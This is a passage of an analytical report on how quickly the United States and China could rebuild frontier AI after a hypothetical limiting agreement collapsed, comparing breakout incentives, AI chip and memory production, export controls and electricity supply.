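# Unequal Rebuilding Speed Between the United States and China Under an AI Agreement

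## What would it mean to rebuild frontier AI after a deal ends, and why does relative speed matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, which need very large amounts of computing to train and run. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Some researchers have proposed that the two governments agree to limit the technology, usually because they fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control. No such agreement exists. If the two governments made one and it later failed, both would start rebuilding what they had given up, and one would probably finish first. Each government's guess about who that would be matters well before any agreement ends, because it affects how much the government is willing to give up and how far it trusts the other.

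### What limits on AI would leave behind

To make a frontier model, a developer runs a learning algorithm over a huge body of data on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then runs the finished model on similar chips to serve users. The chips sit in data centres, which need a large and steady supply of electricity, and the whole enterprise costs billions of dollars. Researchers supply the algorithms, and engineers supply the practical knowledge needed to keep a large training run from failing. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone who has the file can copy.

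*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes AI progress to the large-scale use of specialised chips and to better algorithms. Governments could limit chips far more easily than algorithms. Chips are expensive, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier training takes thousands of them, so inspectors can find and count them. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip; sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Knowledge is much harder to inspect. A government can forbid research and let inspectors interview researchers, but engineers who have already trained frontier models still know how to do it.

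So any realistic limit would leave each country with a latent AI base, meaning the chips, factories, power, money, people and know-how from which it could rebuild frontier AI. That base might grow while the agreement held. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements would end, assumes a cap on the computing used to train a model and notes that progress would continue under it, because better data and algorithms would keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. Two states that lived under a cap for ten years would probably know more about AI at the end than at the start, even if their chips had aged.

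### Breakout, race and lead

Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that an agreement had limited, stored or removed. The faster rebuilder is the state that would need less time to regain a given level of AI.

Breakout is one party's departure from the limits, secret or open, while the other still complies. A hidden data centre would be a secret breakout. An open one might begin with a lawful notice of withdrawal, since most treaties let a state leave. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and found that none set particular criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly specify how a single state may leave before the goal is met. The parties can still disagree about whether a departure was lawful. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's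 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

When both parties rebuild at once, they are in a reconstitution race. It could start without anyone cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest country would undo a US-China agreement that lacked worldwide enforcement, likely within a couple of years, and Finke thinks a third country being about to overtake the signatories is a likely legal ground for leaving. Finke also notes that if an agreement had a fixed expiry date and AI developers felt sure nobody would renew it, they could start the race early by spending the agreement's final period preparing.

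The response window is the time a complying state has to notice a breakout and act before it loses its position. How much it could lose depends on whether the other side can gain a decisive lead, meaning a lead long enough that the leader can impose its will or prevent its rival from catching up.

Nobody knows how long a decisive lead in AI would have to be. By the figure Finke uses, American models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that lead has not let the United States dictate to China or stop it from following. But the importance of a month's lead depends on how much AI improves in that month. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AIs take over AI research and, in months or a few years, produce systems far beyond human ability. If such a loop occurs, a lead of half a year at the right moment might be decisive, while even several years might not be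 enough if progress stays gradual and easy to copy.

### Four depths of limits

How much a state would have to rebuild depends on what the agreement took away. The possibilities run from shallow to deep, in four levels:

1. Training stopped: the chips go on serving customers with existing models, so a state would only have to turn some of them back to training and reassemble its research teams.
2. Chips stored: the chips sit idle under watch, so a state would have to take them out, reinstall them in data centres with enough power and get them working together again.
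3. Chips destroyed: the parties destroy their chips down to an agreed remainder, so a state would have to manufacture new ones in fabs (factories that make chips) that are still running.
4. Fabs closed or dismantled: a state would have to reopen or rebuild its factories, with their machines and trained staff, before it could make the first new chip.

The MIRI draft sits near the first level, since it would cap new training while leaving today's AI in use. Rebuilding from there might take weeks or months, while rebuilding from the fourth level would probably take years. Building data centres falls somewhere in between. According to figures Finke cites, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) would take 12 months.

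Depth also changes which assets matter. After a halt to training, the state with more working chips has the advantage. If the chips are gone, the advantage passes to whichever state can make new ones fastest, and if the fabs are gone too, to whichever can build and equip factories fastest. The leading country could well differ from one level to the next.

A state can lead in today's models and still be slower to rebuild. Its lead comes from the chips, data centres and trained weights it has accumulated, while its rebuilding speed depends on how quickly it can replace them. For example, a country might own most of the world's AI chips but buy them from factories abroad. If its chips were destroyed under an agreement, it would have to wait for those factories to make more. A rival with worse chips but its own fabs and spare electricity might then reach a given level of AI capability sooner,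 though it might not if its fabs were bad enough. Industrial data is needed to tell whether either case fits the United States and China, and the answer may differ for chips, power and money.

### Why the difference counts for more than the times

Suppose one party breaks out of the agreement and the other can respond only by rebuilding too. Let B be the number of months the breaking party needs to regain some dangerous level of AI, C the number the complying party needs, and D the delay before the complying party notices and starts. The breaking party gets there after B months and the complying party after D + C, so the breaking party's lead is D + C − B. If L is the shortest lead that would be decisive, the complying party has a response window of L + B − C months, and it must start rebuilding before that window closes to prevent a decisive lead.

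Only the difference between the two rebuilding times appears in it. Some invented numbers show what follows. Take a decisive lead of 12 months, a faster rebuilder that needs 6 months and a slower one that needs 10:

| Case (L = 12 months) | Faster rebuilder needs | Slower rebuilder needs | Slower one's window if the faster breaks out | Faster one's window if the slower breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
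| Starting case | 6 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| A year added to both | 18 | 22 | 8 | 16 |
| Both times five times longer | 30 | 50 | −8 | 32 |

In the starting case, the slower state has half as long to react as the faster one. Adding a year to both rebuilding times doesn't change how long either state has to react, but lengthening both in proportion changes it a great deal. A deeper agreement may well have that proportional effect, since a country that is slow at making chips is likely to be slow at rebuilding chip factories too. In the last row, the slower state's time to react is negative, meaning it would face a decisive lead even if both sides started rebuilding on the same day.

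The sum leaves out several factors. A long rebuilding time helps the complying state because a three-year project is harder to hide than a three-month one and leaves more time for diplomacy, sanctions or a military strike. A slower rebuilder might also shorten its time by stealing weights or buying chips from a third country. The sum also assumes that chips remain the bottleneck. In the online discussion of one proposal, a commenter asked what would keep a deal stable if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew of it, since each could then run it in secret. In that case, differences in industrial strength would matter much less, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on D, the delay before anyone noticed.

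### Breakout or insurance

People who think about unequal rebuilding speed can draw opposite conclusions from it.

One expectation is that the government able to rebuild faster would break out of the agreement first. If it is confident of winning a race to rebuild, it has less to fear from the agreement ending than its rival does. This gives it a reason to leave first in a crisis, when a lead looks more valuable and suspicion of cheating is high. The slower government can foresee this, so it has a reason to leave even earlier, while a head start might still make up for its slower rebuilding.

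The other expectation is that the faster rebuilder accepts deep cuts because it could always recover. A government that trusts its factories to replace chips quickly is more willing to destroy chips that a less confident government would keep. The slower rebuilder holds out for shallow limits, or insists that the agreement also cover the other side's factories.

The same government might sign a deep agreement in a calm year because it expected to rebuild quickly, and then use that speed to break out in a bad year.

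How much a speed advantage tempts a government to leave the deal depends largely on why it signed. If its leaders believed that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone, they would have little reason to want to build it first, and a speed advantage would tempt them very little. If they signed mainly to hold back a rival, they would still want to win the race. It also matters what else would hold them to the deal. In the case Finke works through, where neither side can remotely switch off the other's chips, the great powers would have only minor material reasons to comply, and the main restraint would be the damage to their reputations. That restraint seems weak in a serious crisis, although Finke adds that reputation would be worth more if there were continued gains from trade.

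Neither expectation accounts for the fact that governments would be acting on estimates of rebuilding speed that nobody could test without breaking the agreement. These estimates would rest on what industry could do before the limits began, and would become less accurate every year.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on its development. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side, with the next round due in November. Such a channel might one day help a government ask about a suspected breakout,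 but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the agenda was for the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination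 against AI's security risks and for always keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The most concrete result of their meeting was on military AI, where Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in decisions that use it. In the same interview he argued that American labs needed to keep their lead, and that week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

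Detailed proposals for an actual limit are recent and come from outside government. MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the treaty's drawbacks and say that the political will for it does not yet exist. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* quoted the scenario's call for a "verified slowdown" and reported that its six authors know how hard the politics are.

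One reader who commented on the plan took it to assume that the slowdown treaty would eventually collapse and the arms race would resume, so the treaty's value lay in the safety research done in the meantime. If this interpretation is right, the plan assumes a race to rebuild frontier AI, and the two countries' relative speed would decide who came out ahead.

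## Which country could make AI chips faster?

The United States could now get new AI chips far faster than China. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, will produce about 25 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as Huawei, its main Chinese rival. But Nvidia relies on other companies' factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, so the American advantage would last only as long as those factories kept delivering. Huawei is working to need fewer foreign suppliers each year.

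### Four steps and who controls them

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic die hold the model's data and feed it to the die very quickly. An interposer, a base layer full of fine wiring, connects them. Producing the chip therefore requires designing and making the logic die, making the memory, and packaging the pieces together. Every step is necessary, so a country with plenty of logic dies but no memory has very few useful AI chips.

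American companies lead in design. Nvidia brings out a new architecture about every two years (Blackwell in 2024, Rubin in 2026, Feynman planned for 2028), and Google has its own line of chips, which it gets through Broadcom. Huawei plans a new version of its Ascend chip every year. Huawei's bigger weakness is the software that developers need to use its chips well. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, the Chinese lab DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Designs and software are files, so both countries would keep theirs under an agreement that destroyed chips.

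A fab makes logic dies by printing circuits onto silicon wafers, which are later cut into individual dies. The finest circuits need the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. By Epoch's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

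Repeated exposure also slows production. A batch of AI chips takes roughly eight months to make at SMIC and roughly three at TSMC, so the American side would have a head start of about five months if both restarted from empty production lines. Adding capacity takes much longer. CNAS estimates that a new advanced fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes more.

HBM makers stack ordinary memory dies on top of one another, and HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to market data in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*. CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM.

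Packaging is China's strongest step in making AI chips. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have spent decades assembling chips for foreign customers, and export controls don't cover many of the machines used for packaging. But TSMC packages nearly every major AI chip. Its packaging capacity limited AI chip production across the industry in 2023, though it has expanded a lot since.

### The chips already installed

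A country's AI computing power consists of the chips it has already installed (the stock) and grows with the new chips that arrive each month (the flow). The United States leads in both, but by different amounts.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of about seven to one overstates the difference in what the two sides can use while trade is open, because Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. If an agreement collapsed, Chinese companies would probably lose access to those rented chips first.

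*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an older paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected a smaller gap, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. It counted weak and strong chips equally and assumed large deliveries of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, whose sales both governments later restricted. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on these totals. Barath Harithas, who wrote it, argued that China only needs to concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, and that it could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. He thought this would stop working once a single model needed millions of chips, which he expected by 2030.

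Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by what each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates overlap, and two earlier estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, were similar. Customs records are a separate hint of smuggling. In 2024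 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

An agreement to store or destroy chips would be especially hard to apply to any that their owners have strong reasons not to declare. A few hundred thousand undeclared chips could be a large share of those China had left.

### The flow of new chips

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, or about 73,000 and 1.9 million a month. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. If smuggled chips are a third of China's stock, that stock was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is close to Nvidia's estimated monthly output.

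The comparison leaves out other suppliers in both countries. Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than double what Huawei will make in the whole year. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production by computing power, so adding its domestic competitors would raise the Chinese figure by about a quarter. The gap between the countries is probably somewhat larger than the gap between the two companies.

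Nobody outside Huawei can count its chips directly, so Epoch worked from the memory that Huawei could get hold of and asked how many chips each supply would support:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Type of memory | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | Probably CXMT |
| 430,000 Ascend 910C | Mostly older HBM | Samsung stacks stockpiled before US controls took effect, plus memory smuggled in 2025 |
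| 240,000 Ascend 950DT | HBM | The Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DT | HBM | Smuggled in 2026 |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, which agrees with the total. The split is less certain because Epoch's smuggling figure, which it describes as highly speculative, rests on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Even so, at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed that Huawei would make more than was likely and reached a similar result, with Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

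H100-equivalents count rated computing power, so they probably overstate Huawei's output, because its immature software leaves more of each chip idle. They also ignore memory speed, where Huawei does better. Measured by memory speed, chips with Chinese-made HBM would reach about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028, compared with 1% by computing power.

### Why memory holds China back

China can make more logic dies than it can use for AI, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) estimated that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of them. It also estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million of its 910C chips in 2026 if memory were not a limit, but would make about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

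Huawei managed more than that because it still had foreign memory and redesigned its product. Half of its 2026 chips don't use HBM. Epoch thinks that, when running a finished model, these chips are suited to reading the user's input but are much worse at producing the answer. Patel and colleagues had judged the type of memory these chips use unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are therefore worth less for rebuilding frontier AI than the same number of chips with HBM.

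The stockpile should run out this year. It dates from around December 2024, when the US government announced controls on HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before the controls took effect. Epoch expects that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

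The latest news gives little reason to raise these forecasts. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM in many of today's leading chips, as The Information first reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But according to an October 28 Reuters report relayed by Popa, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output is usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like the previous generation. CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. Chinese chip designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50% the month before because memory was so scarce. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. If Huawei's supplier is foreign, Epoch's figure for chips with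 Chinese HBM is too high.

Government intervention could raise AI chip production above market forecasts. HBM takes up only about 9% of CXMT's memory wafers in 2026, and the Chinese government could order the company to convert more. Raising the share to half would multiply HBM output by five or six and shrink the 2026 gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese-made parts from nearly 200-fold to about 35-fold. CXMT would first have to get the tools to convert its lines. The American side could divert capacity to AI chips too, since phones have historically used far more of TSMC's advanced production than AI chips have.

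### How far behind the chips are

Even with more memory, Huawei would be held back by its slower chips. Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The current Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and the first Ascend likely to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 is due in late 2028. Epoch estimates that by then Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will have fallen from 73 times to 11 times, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte will have grown from about 3 times to 9.

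Huawei tries to compensate by wiring more chips together. It plans to ship systems this year that link up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack. This helps with some kinds of work, but data has to pass through several layers of network to reach a distant chip, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much this reduces performance. Larger systems also need more electricity, but China has plenty.

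### What the United States still sells to China

The gap depends heavily on American policy, which has changed often. The US government first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, then tightened the rules in 2023 and again, for HBM, in 2024. It has since loosened some of them and now licenses sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip stronger than anything Huawei makes. Few H200s seem to have reached China at first. CNAS reports that when uncertainty over the rules stalled sales in March 2026, Nvidia moved the H200's TSMC capacity to its newer Rubin chips for American customers. Meanwhile, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

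Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2 by a research firm that specialises in China, explains what the Commerce Department's tightening in November 2026 changed. The new rule closes the loophole through which Chinese developers rented American chips in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and limits Chinese designers' access to foreign fabs. The firm's researchers estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than all Chinese firms together, including what those firms rent, under two American policies:

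| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, with rental through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

They think a muddled path between the two is most likely. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as American policy. In the strict scenario, it determines whether the gap is 17-fold or 5-fold.

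Negotiations over an AI agreement would probably include these controls. Patel and colleagues noted that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked for looser limits on HBM but not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. If the United States let China buy Korean HBM in exchange for limiting AI, it would give up the control that most limits Chinese chip output.

### An advantage that belongs to an alliance

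American companies can't make many of their best chips without Taiwan. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the future of the American AI industry. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona. The first now makes four-nanometre chips, and the company plans five more as part of a $165 billion investment. But customers have already booked all the capacity of the fourth fab, which TSMC hasn't started building.

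Losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China's economy more than that of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its analyst Daniel Carey modelled a Taiwan crisis and a broader decoupling with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other and so show how a chip shortage would affect producers of cars, phones and machines. China assembles much of the world's electronics, which probably explains a good part of the result. A separate estimate, published by Insurance Journal (2026), is that a war over Taiwan would reduce first-year output by 11% in China, 6.6% in the United States and 23% in South Korea.

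These figures are about whole economies. For AI chips I would expect the opposite, because Nvidia's logic dies come from TSMC while Huawei's increasingly come from SMIC. Huawei would also be affected if, as Patel and colleagues believed, it was getting network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. But SMIC would keep running, while most of Nvidia's supply would stop. Nvidia's output would have to fall by 96% to match Huawei's in 2026, and a complete loss of Taiwan might cause a fall nearly that large. The United States would still have its installed chips, seven times China's, so the crisis would hurt it least if a shallow agreement had left those chips in place.

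Even without a war, the United States would need the cooperation of TSMC, the Korean memory makers, ASML and their governments to rebuild after an agreement. Those governments, which might have signed the agreement themselves, would probably help if China had broken out first. But some might hesitate if the United States had, and even a few months' delay would use up much of the American head start. Allies have been slow to act before. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American export controls six months late or never.

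China can also put pressure on the supply chain. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. China used this leverage in 2025, when it cut off rare earths and magnets. The US commerce secretary then said that letting Nvidia sell chips to China again was necessary to restart the supply.

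RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an older tabletop exercise in which participants acted out a crisis over Taiwan's chips. The United States never gained an advantage, whether Taiwan's unification with China was peaceful or contested, and the researchers took this as a reason to build more fabs in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) puts more weight on allies, arguing that the United States can match China's industrial scale only in a coalition with them.

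### Could China close the gap after 2030?

The optimistic case for China begins with its growing chipmaking capacity. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and some reports suggested that its fabs might out-produce SMIC within a year. Memory production could grow even faster. Epoch thinks CXMT could reasonably make ten times as much HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026.

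Epoch also worked out a scenario very favourable to China, in which the country's memory makers together start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026, but at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so China would still be far behind in relative terms. If the AI that people feared needed some fixed amount of computing, though, China could reach that amount quickly with this output, and the United States would lead by only months.

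Huawei lacks EUV machines, so it plans to improve its chips by stacking layers of logic vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a process far more advanced than SMIC's. Many of the tools for stacking two layers are free of export controls.

Large chips are hard to make by stacking logic dies. In Epoch's example, if 70% of Huawei's small phone dies were free of defects, about half of two-layer stacks would work. With the same number of defects per unit area, only about 1% of stacks would work for dies of the largest size, which leading AI chips need. Huawei can reduce the problem by using smaller dies, as it did with the Ascend 950, and by practising on phone chips for several years first. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a much better manufacturing process.

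Lithography would matter most in the long run, and forecasts about it have been the least reliable. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project expected commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion DUV machines, the best that China can legally buy, in the mid-2030s. A month later, a state-backed company in Shanghai had reportedly begun mass production, with the first machines due this year at SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts this "mass production" at only about five machines a year, against 130 from ASML, so the forecast may still be right.

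EUV is further off. James notes that China's prototype machine has made no chips. In October a Chinese start-up showed its own 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it was three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one part of an EUV machine, so Chinese fabs seem unlikely to print the finest circuits in quantity before the early 2030s, and it could easily take longer.

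An agreement might help China catch up by slowing its competitors' expansion more than its own. TSMC and the memory makers expand only when they expect demand to last. They invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI demand took off, and TSMC's chief executive has said that overbuilding would be a disaster for the company. A treaty that capped AI would remove much of the demand that pays for their new fabs. Chinese expansion depends less on demand, because the government wants self-sufficiency for its own sake and has put $2 billion from a state fund into CXMT. Unless the treaty also limited fabs, the American lead in chipmaking would probably shrink over ten years of limits.

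## Which country could power and house the chips faster?

China could power and house the chips faster. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new supply much faster. For now this helps China little in AI, because it doesn't have enough chips to use the power it could provide. Meanwhile, American companies can buy chips faster than American grids can connect them.

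### What a data centre needs besides chips

A gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It needs power stations to generate that electricity, high-voltage lines to carry it, and transformers on site to lower its voltage. The chips turn almost all of the electricity into heat, so the building also needs pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Operators add backup generators and, increasingly, batteries, because the load at an AI site can swing by more than half its capacity within a second.

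Cooling and power conversion add 10% to 20% to the computers' electricity use at the best large sites and 50% to 70% at older ones, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the average wait at two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Dataconomy, citing earlier IEA research, reported that the wait can reach a decade in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres.

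The longest wait in the United States is usually for the grid connection. In China it seems to be for the building and its equipment, though this is partly a guess from how quickly sites go up, since there are few public figures on how long Chinese sites wait for a connection. At one large Huawei site, buildings have taken about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Chinese builders' waits for transformers and turbines are probably shorter than the IEA's worldwide figures, since China makes much of its own electrical equipment and burns little gas for power.

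### Two grids compared

China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year and the United States a little over 4,000. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA forecasts that demand will grow this year by 5.5% in China and by close to 2% in the United States. That would add about 85 TWh in the United States and about 550 TWh in China, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025 (485 TWh). Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

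China is also building far more generating capacity. It added 434 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of utility-scale generation and storage, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. As the post notes, the two figures cover different categories, and solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sun. If China's new turbines and panels produce about a sixth of their rated output over a year, roughly as the existing ones do, the 434 GW will average about 70 GW, or some 600 TWh a year. Ordinary growth in demand from factories and electric cars will take most of that.

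China has some idle power. It wasted more than 5% of its wind and solar output in 2025, up from 4.1% of wind and 3.2% of solar the year before, according to IEA data relayed by AEA, an energy association. That probably comes to around 100 TWh, enough on paper to run 11 GW of load all year. But data centres could use only part of it, because much of it is generated when nobody needs it or in regions without enough transmission lines. Coal plants are a larger reserve, since they run at only about half their capacity on average. The government's Eastern Data, Western Compute programme also steers energy-intensive sites to western regions with cheap electricity, and Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

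American developers mostly have to queue for a grid connection. In Texas, for example, large new users had asked for 63 GW of connections by December 2024, and about three-quarters of them were data centres. By January 2026 the requests had passed 230 GW, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. Developers will never build most of these projects, but the grid operator has to check that the grid can handle each one, so speculative requests delay the real projects.

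The IEA found the same mismatch elsewhere in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the whole grid now supplies at its peak. Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports from the same outlook that 93 large AI sites would together need around 50 GW, about Britain's peak demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the outlook's forecast for data centre electricity use in 2030 as about 1,000 TWh, slightly more than the 950 TWh the agency forecast in April.

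Rules cause part of the delay, and a government can change rules faster than it can build power lines. The IEA estimates in *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* that grids could soon admit up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW of projects now stuck in queues worldwide. Grids would need better equipment on existing lines and more flexible connections, such as those where a site agrees to cut its demand when power is short. An American government that treated rebuilding as an emergency would probably start with these measures.

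Both governments want data centres, but projects in the United States face more local resistance. At least 37 states offer tax incentives and the federal government has tried to speed up permits, but opponents still blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Most large sites are close to voters. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of 100,000 people. In China the constraint is political. President Xi and other senior officials have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers have cancelled a large number of projects. If the Chinese government decided to rebuild, it could presumably remove that constraint in a few weeks.

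### Ways round the American grid

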